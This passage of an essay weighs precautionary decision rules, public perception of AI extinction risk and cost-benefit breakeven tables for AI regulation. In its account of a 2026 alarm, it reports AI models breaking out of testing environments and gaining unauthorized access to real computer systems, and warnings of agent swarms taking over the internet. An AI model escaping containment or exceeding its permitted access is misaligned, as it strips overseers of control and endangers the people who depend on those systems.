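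Precautions can also fail or cause harm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a proposed treaty to stop work that could lead to superintelligence. A government that wrongly refused to sign would risk human extinction, while one that wrongly agreed to halt would forgo AI's economic, scientific and medical benefits and could fall behind countries that didn't sign or that broke the treaty. If one of those countries then built a dangerous system, the government that halted could suffer the catastrophe as well.

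This possibility can reverse the result of the maximin rule. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying and nobody fully understands why. Adding iron acetate might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. Some scientists think the treatment will work, some think the lake will recover without it, and some think the lake will die either way. If the third group is right, adding the chemical means losing the lake and harming the animals, which is the worst outcome, so under maximin one should do nothing.

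The decision to halt AI could have the same structure. The table uses the earlier values and adds a case in which the halt fails. In that case, I rated halting slightly worse than continuing because people would go without AI's benefits and still suffer the catastrophe.

| | AI is safe | AI is dangerous and a halt works | AI is dangerous and a halt fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
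| Halt | 0 | 0 | −1,010 |

The worst outcome of continuing is −1,000 and the worst outcome of halting is −1,010, so a government following maximin would continue. It would give up its only chance of preventing extinction to avoid a trivial additional loss. Following a rule associated with extreme caution can therefore mean rejecting any precaution that might not work.

The minimax regret rule avoids this result. It selects the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the difference between an option's value and the best value available in the same circumstances. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse this rule with maximin, although the two agree only in special cases. In the table, the maximum regret from continuing is 1,000, which occurs if a halt would have worked. The maximum regret from halting is 100,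 which occurs if AI was safe all along, so under minimax regret governments should halt.

Minimax regret suits AI better than maximin because it counts lost benefits as well as disasters. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses it to choose how much computing power to commit to safety research when nobody knows how productive that research will be. The paper compares commitments across 13 possible versions of the technology to find the one with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best choice for each version. However, minimax regret requires numbers for how much better one outcome is than another, whereas maximin requires only a ranking. If the benefits of AI in the table were worth 2,000 instead of 100, minimax regret would favor continuing, and there is no agreed way to weigh curing diseases against everyone's death.

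Neither rule shows how a government should divide its budget. Sunstein imagines a society that faces up to 1,000 potential catastrophes with unknown odds, and as many lesser dangers with known odds of up to 90%. Spending heavily to eliminate even one of the catastrophes might leave nothing for dangers that were almost certain to strike. In work on an earlier book, he went further and argued that a strong precautionary principle would forbid everything, because regulating and not regulating both carry risks. The encyclopedia calls this a straw man, since most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers of regulating and not regulating are seldom equal. But it also says that precautions shouldn't raise the overall level of danger.

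### When waiting to learn is imprudent

Despite these reservations, Sunstein ends by supporting precaution, though he thinks no rule can settle the hardest cases. When the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he considers strong protective measures reasonable, and he lists AI among his examples. He writes that such measures will help us sleep better at night, and he accepts that we may take too many of them.

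This conclusion is striking because Sunstein spent years criticizing regulators for responding to fear. However, he calls strong measures reasonable, not obligatory, and doesn't say which measures he means. Earlier in the paper, he warns that the best outcomes of a new technology may be miracles, and that governments should remember this before trying to eliminate its risks.

The case for precaution depends heavily on whether waiting is imprudent. Delay can turn uncertainty into risk, because agencies may be able to estimate the probabilities as evidence accumulates. The White House's guidance on cost-benefit analysis used to suggest that agencies consider delaying a decision when they lacked data, though it recognized that delay has costs. Ideally, an agency would compare those costs with the value of what it might learn, but Sunstein observes that the missing information usually makes this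 comparison impossible too.

For AI, the strongest reason not to wait is that the decisive evidence might be the disaster itself. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) draw a comparison with small island states in the 1991 climate negotiations. The states' representative said they couldn't wait for conclusive proof, because "the proof, we fear, will kill us." Druzin and colleagues also argue that humanity may have only one chance with AI, since people who lost control of a superintelligent system couldn't correct the mistake.

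People can learn a lot about AI before any catastrophe. Researchers can test whether models deceive their developers, and companies can report failures in systems that are too weak to threaten humanity. Waiting for this evidence is reasonable as long as it arrives while governments can still act on it. Waiting becomes imprudent if a dangerous system could appear with little warning, or if an effective response takes longer to prepare than the warning allows. Governments could therefore build the capacity to stop AI development before deciding whether to use it, although critics such as Thierer consider that capacity itself dangerous.

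### Tokson's case for regulating AI now

Tokson applies maximin to AI most directly. He argues that when a technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe and its costs and benefits are uncertain, governments should choose the policy with the best worst case. He calls AI a prime example and rejects even a flexible wait-and-see approach. Before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he described the bill as a small step in the right direction. He claims that uncertainty alone is no reason to do nothing, but he doesn't think it settles the question, since policymakers might still decide that AI's uncertain benefits outweigh its uncertain harms.

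That claim is persuasive, but maximin is a poor argument for SB 1047, the bill Tokson supports. Safety tests, audits and the ability to shut a model down could make a catastrophe less likely, but not impossible. The worst outcome would be extinction with or without the bill, so a government that compared only worst outcomes would see no difference. To justify the bill, Tokson needs to say that it makes the worst outcome less probable, which is an argument from expected value. Taken literally, maximin supports only measures that would rule the catastrophe out, such as a perfectly enforced worldwide halt.

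His use of expert estimates creates another difficulty. If the chance of extinction really is about 10%, ordinary cost-benefit reasoning would support a great deal of precaution without maximin. Maximin might apply if the estimates have no basis, but then they can't show that the danger is substantial. They could still provide some evidence that the threat is realistic, since they show that many people who understand the technology take it seriously, and Gardiner's principle requires little more.

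Druzin and colleagues go further than Tokson and argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because of the risk of extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under that principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. They argue that states have since extended the principle to public health and dangerous technologies, and they combine it with the human right to life. In one ruling they cite, an international tribunal required precaution wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks."

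They acknowledge that lawyers dispute much of this. It is unclear whether the principle requires states to act or only permits them to, and a World Trade Organization panel said in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized it as a general principle of law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to treat it as shifting the burden of proof onto whoever proposes a risky activity. The Rio wording also covers only cost-effective measures, so a state that accepted the duty would still have to work out which restrictions on AI qualified.

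### Price's principle

Price's principle about ignoring disasters, which he sums up as "big bang, low bar," is a way to take an uncertain catastrophe seriously without using maximin. Price still takes probability into account, and he asks how sure people must be that it is small before they ignore the risk.

Price compares the burden of proof in debates about AI risk with the way institutions handle errors. Emergency rooms admit many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is could be fatal. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In each case, the worse mistake determines who has to prove what. Price thinks that wrongly dismissing an extinction risk would be far worse than wrongly taking it seriously, so the burden falls on those who want to dismiss it. His main target is a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*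 that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argues that its editors can't have had the expertise to be sure enough that the risk could be set aside.

*Probing the Improbable* (2008) argues that a very low risk estimate is only as reliable as the argument behind it, which is a related reason to distrust confident dismissals. Suppose an expert has an argument that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion. You are 99% sure that the argument is sound, and you think the chance would be 1% if it weren't. Your overall estimate should be about 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000, which is 100,000 times the expert's figure. Errors have less effect on high estimates. If an argument for a 10% risk has an even chance of being worthless, the overall estimate is still at least 5%. Both 1% figures in the first example are guesses, so the calculation shows why extreme confidence is unwarranted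 but doesn't establish the true risk.

Risk managers often work with rough and disputed probabilities, Price points out in answer to the complaint that nobody has objective ones for AI. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. NASA had to decide whether to launch without large statistical trials that could settle the disagreement.

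Price also considers the Pascal's mugging objection. If even a minuscule probability matters when the stakes are high enough, anyone could justify forbidding anything by describing a terrible enough result. Price calls this a reasonable point and suggests relying on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm. He adds that the objection doesn't apply to AI because the probabilities people give are far from tiny. That reply won't satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, who deny that those figures have any foundation. A safer reply is that nobody has shown the probability to be tiny.

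The principle is most convincing as a reason to investigate. Price goes further and suggests commercial aviation as a crude benchmark for acceptable risk. There are about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, so the chance of a serious accident is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight. He thinks species-threatening AI should be at least that safe. But the risk people should accept depends on the benefits as well as the harm. A flight mainly benefits the few hundred people it puts at risk, while AI could harm or benefit billions. A government might reasonably pay to study a one-in-a-million danger but refuse to give up a valuable technology to avoid it.

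### How far the exception reaches

The charge of probability neglect fails when the odds are wholly unknown. Sunstein, Rawls and Gardiner all describe circumstances in which it is sensible to choose by focusing on the worst case, so critics can't assume that a person who does this has stopped thinking.

But few people believe they know nothing about the risk from AI. To apply Gardiner's principle, they have to judge that extinction is a realistic possibility, which excludes probabilities close to zero. Many would also reject a figure of 99%. Limits like these leave them with bounded uncertainty, so part of the probability neglect critique applies again. If a measure's breakeven probability is above the range, the measure isn't worth its cost on expected value. Someone who demands it anyway because extinction would be so terrible may well be neglecting probability. If the breakeven probability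 is below the range, the measure passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. The exception is needed only for measures whose breakeven probability falls within the range.

For AI, many measures could fall between them, because the range is wide and people disagree about where it ends. Some philosophers would also give the worst outcomes extra weight even when the odds are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) calls this risk-avoidance and argues that it supports the precautionary principle better than a dislike of unknown odds does. On this view, governments could justify some precautions that fail a test based on expected value alone. But they would still have to consider probability, and a danger could be so unlikely that the extra weight made no difference.

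The exception also doesn't contradict the theory of availability cascades, because it concerns how to choose when the odds are unknown, while Kuran and Sunstein explain how people come to believe that a danger is serious. A cascade could lead a community to regard a far-fetched disaster as realistic and then apply maximin to it. So governments would still need experts to examine whether the threat is realistic, whether a halt would work and how much warning there would be.

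## Whether alarm about AI is inflated by vividness or muted by lack of precedent

Critics who call alarm about AI irrational may mean that people ignore the odds of a catastrophe, that they overestimate those odds, or that they are worried mainly because other people are. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true without the others. People could also be worrying too little about AI, because nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever happened.

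### Whether people ignore the odds

In September 2026, millions of people learned that some leading AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) suggests that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. Outsiders hear a safety warning, as if Boeing's head of safety had said that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of catastrophe. But people who refused to fly on those aircraft would be taking the probability seriously. If 10% is a bad estimate, the mistake is in the estimate, not in the public's reaction to it. To show probability neglect, a critic would need evidence that an estimate of 0.01% would have frightened people about as much.

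An experiment could test whether people neglect probability when they judge the risk of an AI catastrophe. Researchers would tell some people to assume that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10, others 1 in 1,000 and others 1 in 100,000. Half of each group would read one plain sentence about the disaster, and the other half a detailed and frightening account. Everyone would then state the longest delay to new AI models, or the highest yearly tax, that they would accept to remove the risk. If people neglect probability, their answers should fall only slightly as the odds fall, and least among those who read the frightening account.

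The experiment should ask other participants the same questions about a duller loss, such as a financial crisis, to separate the effect of fear from people's general insensitivity to small probabilities. Researchers should also ask what participants really believe the odds are, because someone who already believes 10% may not accept 1 in 100,000 for the sake of a survey. The experiment should also include odds much smaller than 1 in 100,000, because some people might give up everything they could spare to remove even that chance of extinction, and would then give the same answer at 1 in 10.

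Surveys that ask people for their own estimates of the risk give only slight evidence of probability neglect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before a talk on AI risk at Harvard in March 2026, 93% of respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, but only 57% put the risk at 40% or higher. At least 36% must therefore have agreed while giving a lower figure. Those answers are consistent, because the wording, taken from the Center for AI Safety's statement, mentions neither the odds of extinction nor what people would have to give up to reduce them. For the same reason, a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement is weak evidence of neglect.

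### Whether people overestimate them

The true odds are unknown, but the public's estimates can be compared with experts'. Slovic found that the public feared nuclear power much more than experts did. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, points out that AI doesn't follow this pattern. In research connected with the 2022 forecasting tournament, 912 college graduates put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 2%, while AI experts put it at 3% and experts on other dangers at 2%. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey found the public less worried than experts about smaller AI disasters.

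This is evidence against the idea that ordinary people are much more frightened than specialists, but it doesn't show that either group is right, and the superforecasters' estimate was much lower. The graduates' figure may also depend heavily on the question's wording, since switching from percentages to odds made a large difference in the same project.

Estimates that jump after a memorable event might be another sign of exaggeration. Mandel followed forecasts on Metaculus from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to July 2023. The median forecast of the chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040 rose from 60% to 92%. The expected date of an AI catastrophe, assuming that one happens this century, moved from July 2050 to August 2038. ChatGPT made advanced AI easier to imagine, but it was also evidence that the technology was improving quickly. News coverage alone doesn't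 explain the change, because the war in Ukraine kept nuclear weapons in the news but had much less effect on the site's forecasts about nuclear catastrophe.

Other figures in Mandel's paper are a better hint of exaggeration. Metaculus asked separately how likely each danger was to be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred. Forecasters gave AI a 41% chance, nuclear war 33%, biotechnology 27%, climate change or geoengineering 5%, and nanotechnology 3%. These add up to 109%, before counting any natural disasters. The forecasters may not have contradicted themselves, because the same people didn't answer every question and a catastrophe can have two causes, such as an AI that designs a virus. But people may well give a danger too much weight when they consider it on its own. That would inflate the estimates for nuclear war and biotechnology too, so it wouldn't mean people are especially irrational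 about AI.

A more direct test would make the danger more vivid and see whether people's views change. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did something like this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it, so alarming coverage can increase alarm, at least in the short term.

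The experiments measured concern, which may have risen because readers thought the outcome more likely or simply because they thought more about it. Reacting to a headline can also be reasonable, since a report that experts are worried is some evidence of danger. In Field's experiment on AI researchers, a vivid account of future AI had no clear effect, which suggests that people who know the subject are harder to sway.

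Hoes and Gilardi were mainly testing the complaint, which Ball and others make, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They found that participants who read about catastrophe stayed just as worried about immediate harms. That is reassuring about individual readers, but it doesn't fully answer Ball, because extinction could still crowd out present harms on a front page or a legislature's calendar, where room is limited.

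### The Harvard audience

In the Harvard study, respondents' mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50.5% to 56.9% in about an hour, and 61% of respondents didn't change their answer. The effect looks much larger in the median, which rose from 50% to 70%, but respondents chose from seven ranges, so the median only moved from one range (40–60%) to the next (60–80%).

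The event centered on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had collected beforehand. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. They had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt they ought to report more worry afterward. The survey also asked them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

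Changes in respondents' estimates varied with how much they already knew. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Newcomers also became considerably more confident in their answers, although an hour is a short time to spend on such a difficult question.

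A critic could say that a good speaker frightened the people least able to resist. Soares could reply that these people were hearing his arguments for the first time, whereas the experts had already taken them into account. The survey can't show which explanation is right. Surveying the same people again a few months later would help, because the effect of a dramatic evening is more likely to fade than the effect of a good argument. Having a dull speaker present the same arguments to another audience would also help.

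### When a disaster has no precedent

Several writers think the bigger problem is that people pay too little attention to unprecedented disasters. In *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner argued that imagining something outside one's experience takes mental effort, so people tend to neglect dangers that have never materialized. Yudkowsky argued similarly in a 2008 essay on cognitive biases that people on flood plains often don't buy flood insurance, even when the government subsidizes it, because they judge the danger by the floods they remember. He thought people may likewise underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it.

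Whether the risk of human extinction is large or small, anyone who considers it will find no past case, because extinction would leave nobody to look back. The lack of precedent is still some evidence against dangers that have existed for thousands of years, such as asteroids, since if they frequently caused extinction, they would probably have done so by now. It is much weaker evidence about AI more capable than people, because nobody has lived with such AI.

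In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener argued that ordinary people tend to worry more than experts about dangers they have experienced or seen in the news, but less than experts about very rare catastrophes. He also thought the size of such a disaster could numb people instead of alarming them. The evidence on AI fits his prediction only loosely. In 2022, AI experts gave a slightly higher estimate of extinction risk than college graduates did, and in 2026 they were much more worried than the public about smaller disasters. But superforecasters were less worried about extinction than the graduates were.

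Sunstein described the same kind of mistake in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, a New Republic article written after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, which asked why some people ignore official warnings. They may be too optimistic about their own chances, or dismiss a danger because they hate thinking about it. They may also remember officials recommending precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. Complacency can then spread through a group, as fear can.

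Judging a risk by how easily examples come to mind can mislead critics of AI regulation as well as its supporters. Critics' lists of past panics, from overpopulation to video games, give readers memorable examples of false alarms. Someone who thinks of those first may underestimate a new danger, just as someone who first thinks of *The Terminator* may overestimate it. Sunstein's remedy was to remind people of cases where things really did go wrong. That is possible for hurricanes, but human extinction has no past cases to recall.

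Science fiction partly makes up for the missing precedent by giving people vivid stories to recall. Coxon, the researcher whose resignation set off the alarm of September 2026, said that AI development "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator,'" according to CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough*. Critics are therefore right that extinction by AI is easier to picture than most unprecedented disasters. But the resemblance to a film can also make a serious warning sound silly, and nobody seems to know which effect is stronger.

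People's stated worries suggest that familiar problems usually matter more to them than catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi's participants were much more concerned about AI's immediate harms than about catastrophic ones. Axios reports that Americans had turned against AI over jobs, power bills and data centers long before extinction entered the mainstream conversation. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 77% of respondents worried that data centers would raise their electricity rates. If people's fears depend on what comes easily to mind, we would expect them to worry about things they can see, such as higher bills and nearby building sites, before extinction, and on the available evidence they do.

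This suggests that vivid stories about killer machines did not dominate public opinion before September 2026. It doesn't prove that the public neglects the risk of extinction, since a person might sensibly worry much more about an electricity bill that will almost certainly rise than about a disaster that probably won't happen.

### The alarm of September 2026

The alarm began after a summer of bad news. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Semafor counted 1,224 AI workers who signed a petition calling for regulation to "pace the frontier" of development, and both companies backed it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed and said he was surprised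 by how much doom there was in the discussion. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the industry might have to slow down so that society could prepare (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). On September 2, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had paused some of its training.

On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the competitive pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making such decisions alone.

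Two of Anthropic's research leaders soon supported Coxon. Hubinger gave the estimate that Ball criticized and admitted that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Samuel Marks, who leads other safety research there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." By Wednesday, X had counted more than 110 million views of Coxon's post, though some may have come from automated accounts.

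The story kept growing for another week. On September 11, International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported that Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind were leaving for independent safety research. The next day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry needed to slow down. Veiga's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reported his warning that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. By September 16, ABC7 San Francisco's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) described a series of such statements from the industry's most powerful executives.

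Lichtenberg reports that politicians also reacted within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell," and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop," according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. He said the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with government could reduce the harms. The Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time.

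### Marcus, Bode and the charge of salesmanship

Gary Marcus, a scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, gave one of the more careful responses in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He defended Coxon against false claims about his career and politics. He thought Coxon was well placed to say what people at the two companies believed, but that knowing how to train an AI model doesn't make someone an expert on war or on how societies survive disasters. Marcus complained that he had never seen anyone explain convincingly how a superintelligent machine with a motive to take over would kill every human.

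That is a good objection to confident predictions of extinction. It is weaker against someone who puts the chance at 10%, because that estimate already allows that such a machine will probably either never exist or fail. It also doesn't cover a permanent loss of human control.

Marcus also argued that talk of doom has made AI companies richer, because investors take it to mean that the technology is extremely powerful. The title of Serazio (2026), *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the same charge. The timing was suspicious, since Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. But investors also had reason to put money into companies whose products were selling well, and Marcus offers no evidence that the warnings made the difference.

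The charge fits Coxon badly. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value (*Scoop*, 2026). That is good evidence that he is sincere, though he could still be mistaken. The investor Azeem Azhar, quoted by SiliconANGLE, suggested a test for Anthropic itself. If the company really believed in the risk, it should say so in its investor filing, where exaggeration and omission can both have legal consequences.

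The journalist Karl Bode was much harsher in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026). He called the prospect of extinction by software completely unsubstantiated and accused news organizations that depend on advertising of whipping up hysteria. He said they hardly mentioned corruption or deregulation, although he thinks broken regulators are a deadlier problem. He accepts that criminals could use AI to develop biological weapons or attack a power grid, and that automated hacking has become frighteningly fast.

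Much of Bode's argument is about whether software is about to become aware. But Coxon's warning, as Huamani quotes it, was about systems that could hack anything and acquire real power and resources, which a system could do without being conscious. Bode is more convincing when he says that the coverage presented personal estimates as findings. Hubinger's figure was his own judgment, and a headline can easily make it look like a measurement.

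### How well the cascade model fits

Parts of Kuran and Sunstein's model fit the events of September 2026. A single post attracted enormous attention, well-placed people repeated its message, and their statements then became news. *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026), reports that executives' calls for a slowdown added to the surge in attention.

The best evidence for a cascade is that similar warnings had much less effect than Coxon's. Jan Leike's criticism of OpenAI when he resigned in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in its first 48 hours. Lichtenberg says cascades often start for arbitrary reasons, such as which accounts share a post first, and that Coxon's larger audience doesn't by itself make his claim more credible than Leike's or Sharma's.

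However, other things had changed between those resignations and Coxon's. AI models had escaped from their test environments, and staff still working at Anthropic endorsed what Coxon said. Lichtenberg also cites polls that found majority opposition to data centers for the first time in February and March 2026, just as Sharma was leaving. By September, many people already distrusted the industry and may have been readier to believe the worst. These explanations are compatible with a cascade, but they make it hard to tell how much of the reaction was imitation.

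View counts are also a poor measure of belief, because they include people who thought Coxon was wrong or scrolled past. To show an informational cascade, a researcher would need to find that people raised their estimates of the risk because others seemed worried. A researcher could test this by showing two groups the same warning, telling only one that it had 100 million views, and comparing their estimates. Polls of the same people before and after September 8 would at least show whether opinion changed.

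The people who spoke up first seem to have formed their views independently. Unlike most residents in the waste dump example, Hubinger and Marks had their own evidence because they worked on the problem professionally. Amodei had told Axios a year earlier that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly." The post probably changed what they were willing to say in public more than what they believed.

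This also matters for the reputational part of the model. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press while expressing fear in private. If he is right, social pressure had been hiding alarm, as in Kuran and Sunstein's hypothetical case about global warming, and his resignation released some of it. The resulting cascade would have made public discussion more honest. But there had already been many public warnings, including the July petition, so the alarm was not completely hidden. Coxon also faced a campaign against his character for speaking up. Doubters faced some pressure too, but Marcus, Bode and Michael all stated their doubts within days, which is not what one would expect if a reputational cascade had silenced dissent.

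Coxon only partly fits the description of an availability entrepreneur. The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, called the episode an "op" and noted that *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive story that Tuesday evening. An arranged exclusive would show that someone planned the publicity, as Gibbs and the NRDC planned theirs, but it wouldn't show that the warning was dishonest. Unlike Gibbs and the NRDC, Coxon wasn't promoting a particular measure. Fortune (2026) complained that he didn't say what should happen next and mostly appealed to other researchers to speak up.

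The last step, from alarm to policy, is the least certain. Cruz's remark did not change any law. The day after the post, Axios reported that Senator Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was arranging a briefing for senators, so he seems to have been working on the issue before the post. The governors of California and New York acted later in the month, but they also had the summer's escapes to deal with. Officials may have acted sooner because the subject was in the news, but the order of events isn't enough to establish this.

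### Alarm among specialists

Much of the alarm came from people who build AI or study its safety, which is awkward for a critique that relies on experts to correct the public's fears. Their concern also predated the publicity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, recalls a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. But specialists can form a cascade of their own. Safety researchers often read the same arguments, work for the same few companies and respect the same senior colleagues, so a hundred worried researchers may have much less independent evidence than a hundred people who formed their views separately. Marks's remark that senior staff worry most could mean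 that they know more, or that people who share the prevailing view get promoted. In the tournament, the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were, which could encourage each of them to trust a consensus that didn't exist. Outsiders can't easily check the researchers' judgment, because insiders see models that the public doesn't. Companies could help by asking their researchers for anonymous estimates before any group discussion and publishing the evidence behind them.

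## How a cost-benefit test comes out across the range of estimates

Outsiders can't settle which experts to believe, but a government may be able to evaluate a rule without doing so. It can work out the rule's breakeven probability, which is the probability of harm at which the rule's expected benefits equal its costs. The experts' disagreement matters only if some of their estimates are above that probability and others are below it. This approach applies to AI the test that Sunstein and other critics of fear-driven regulation recommend.

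### Working out the breakeven probability

For a rule that costs the same amount every year, the formula is:

breakeven yearly probability = yearly cost / (share of the risk removed × loss)

The loss is the value of what the catastrophe would destroy. US policymakers value an average American's life at around $10 million, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). At that value, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion, more than a hundred times what the country produces in a year.

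Suppose an AI safety rule costs $10 billion a year and removes 1% of the risk. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured what such a rule would cost or achieve. The rule breaks even at:

$10 billion / (0.01 × $3.4 quadrillion) ≈ 0.0003, or about 0.03% a year

Forecasters usually give one probability for the whole period to 2100. The table spreads their estimates evenly over 75 years and shows the most that a rule removing 1% of the risk could cost and still pass a cost-benefit test. The middle two estimates are medians from the 2022 forecasting tournament, and the other two come from the groups of skeptical and concerned forecasters who debated each other in 2023.

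| Estimate for 2100 | Average yearly probability | Highest worthwhile yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (skeptical group) | 0.0016% | $0.5 billion |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 0.005% | $1.7 billion |
| 3% (AI experts) | 0.04% | $14 billion |
| 20% (concerned group) | 0.3% | $100 billion |

The $10 billion rule passes on the AI experts' estimate but fails on the superforecasters', where it would return about 17 cents for every dollar. An official unsure which group to trust would have to give the experts' estimate about 70% of the weight for the rule to pass.

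A large slowdown of AI development needs a much higher probability to pass the test. If it cost $1 trillion a year and removed 10% of the risk, it would break even at a risk of about 0.3% a year. Only the concerned group's estimate reaches that level, and it barely does. That estimate also covered some disasters short of extinction, so a loss of $3.4 quadrillion may be too high for it.

At the other extreme, suppose a reporting requirement costs $100 million a year and removes a tenth of 1% of the risk. It breaks even if the risk is 0.003% a year, so it passes on the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates but not on the skeptical group's. These three measures cost $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion for each 1% of the risk they remove, and the higher that cost, the higher the risk must be for a measure to pass.

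### Rules that fail, backfire or delay cures

The share of the risk that a rule removes is probably the hardest number to estimate. If a rule removes none of the risk, it isn't justified, however likely catastrophe is. This could happen if, for example, a company published a safety plan and then built exactly what it would have built anyway.

A higher probability of catastrophe makes a rule worse if the rule increases the risk. A slowdown could increase the risk by letting less careful developers take the lead. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the $1 trillion slowdown removes 10% of the risk and a 40% chance that it adds 10%. On average it removes 2%, so its breakeven probability rises from 0.3% to about 1.5% a year. At that rate, extinction by 2100 would be more likely than not. Someone very worried about AI could therefore reasonably oppose a slowdown because they doubt it would work.

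A rule's cost includes the benefits it delays. If a slowdown held back medical advances that would have saved 100,000 American lives a year, its yearly cost would rise by another $1 trillion and its breakeven probability would double. Jones found in earlier work that relatively large risks of extinction can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality.

A rule can also have benefits unrelated to extinction. If the $10 billion rule prevented $5 billion of damage a year from cyberattacks, its net cost would be $5 billion and its breakeven probability would be half as high. If it prevented $10 billion of damage a year, its benefits would cover its cost even if the chance of extinction were zero.

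### How much the assumptions matter

The $10 million figure comes from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, not from pricing a whole life. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* explains that researchers ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of dying that year by a small amount, often about 1 in 10,000, or infer it from choices such as taking a dangerous job for extra pay. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 reduction, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

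The rules in these examples make only small changes to anyone's risk. On the AI experts' estimate, the $10 billion rule lowers each American's chance of dying by about 4 in a million a year, at a cost of $29 per person. Even the slowdown, at its breakeven point, lowers it by only about 3 in 10,000. The method suits changes this small, but it would make little sense to use it to price certain death, since few people could pay $10 million to avoid it.

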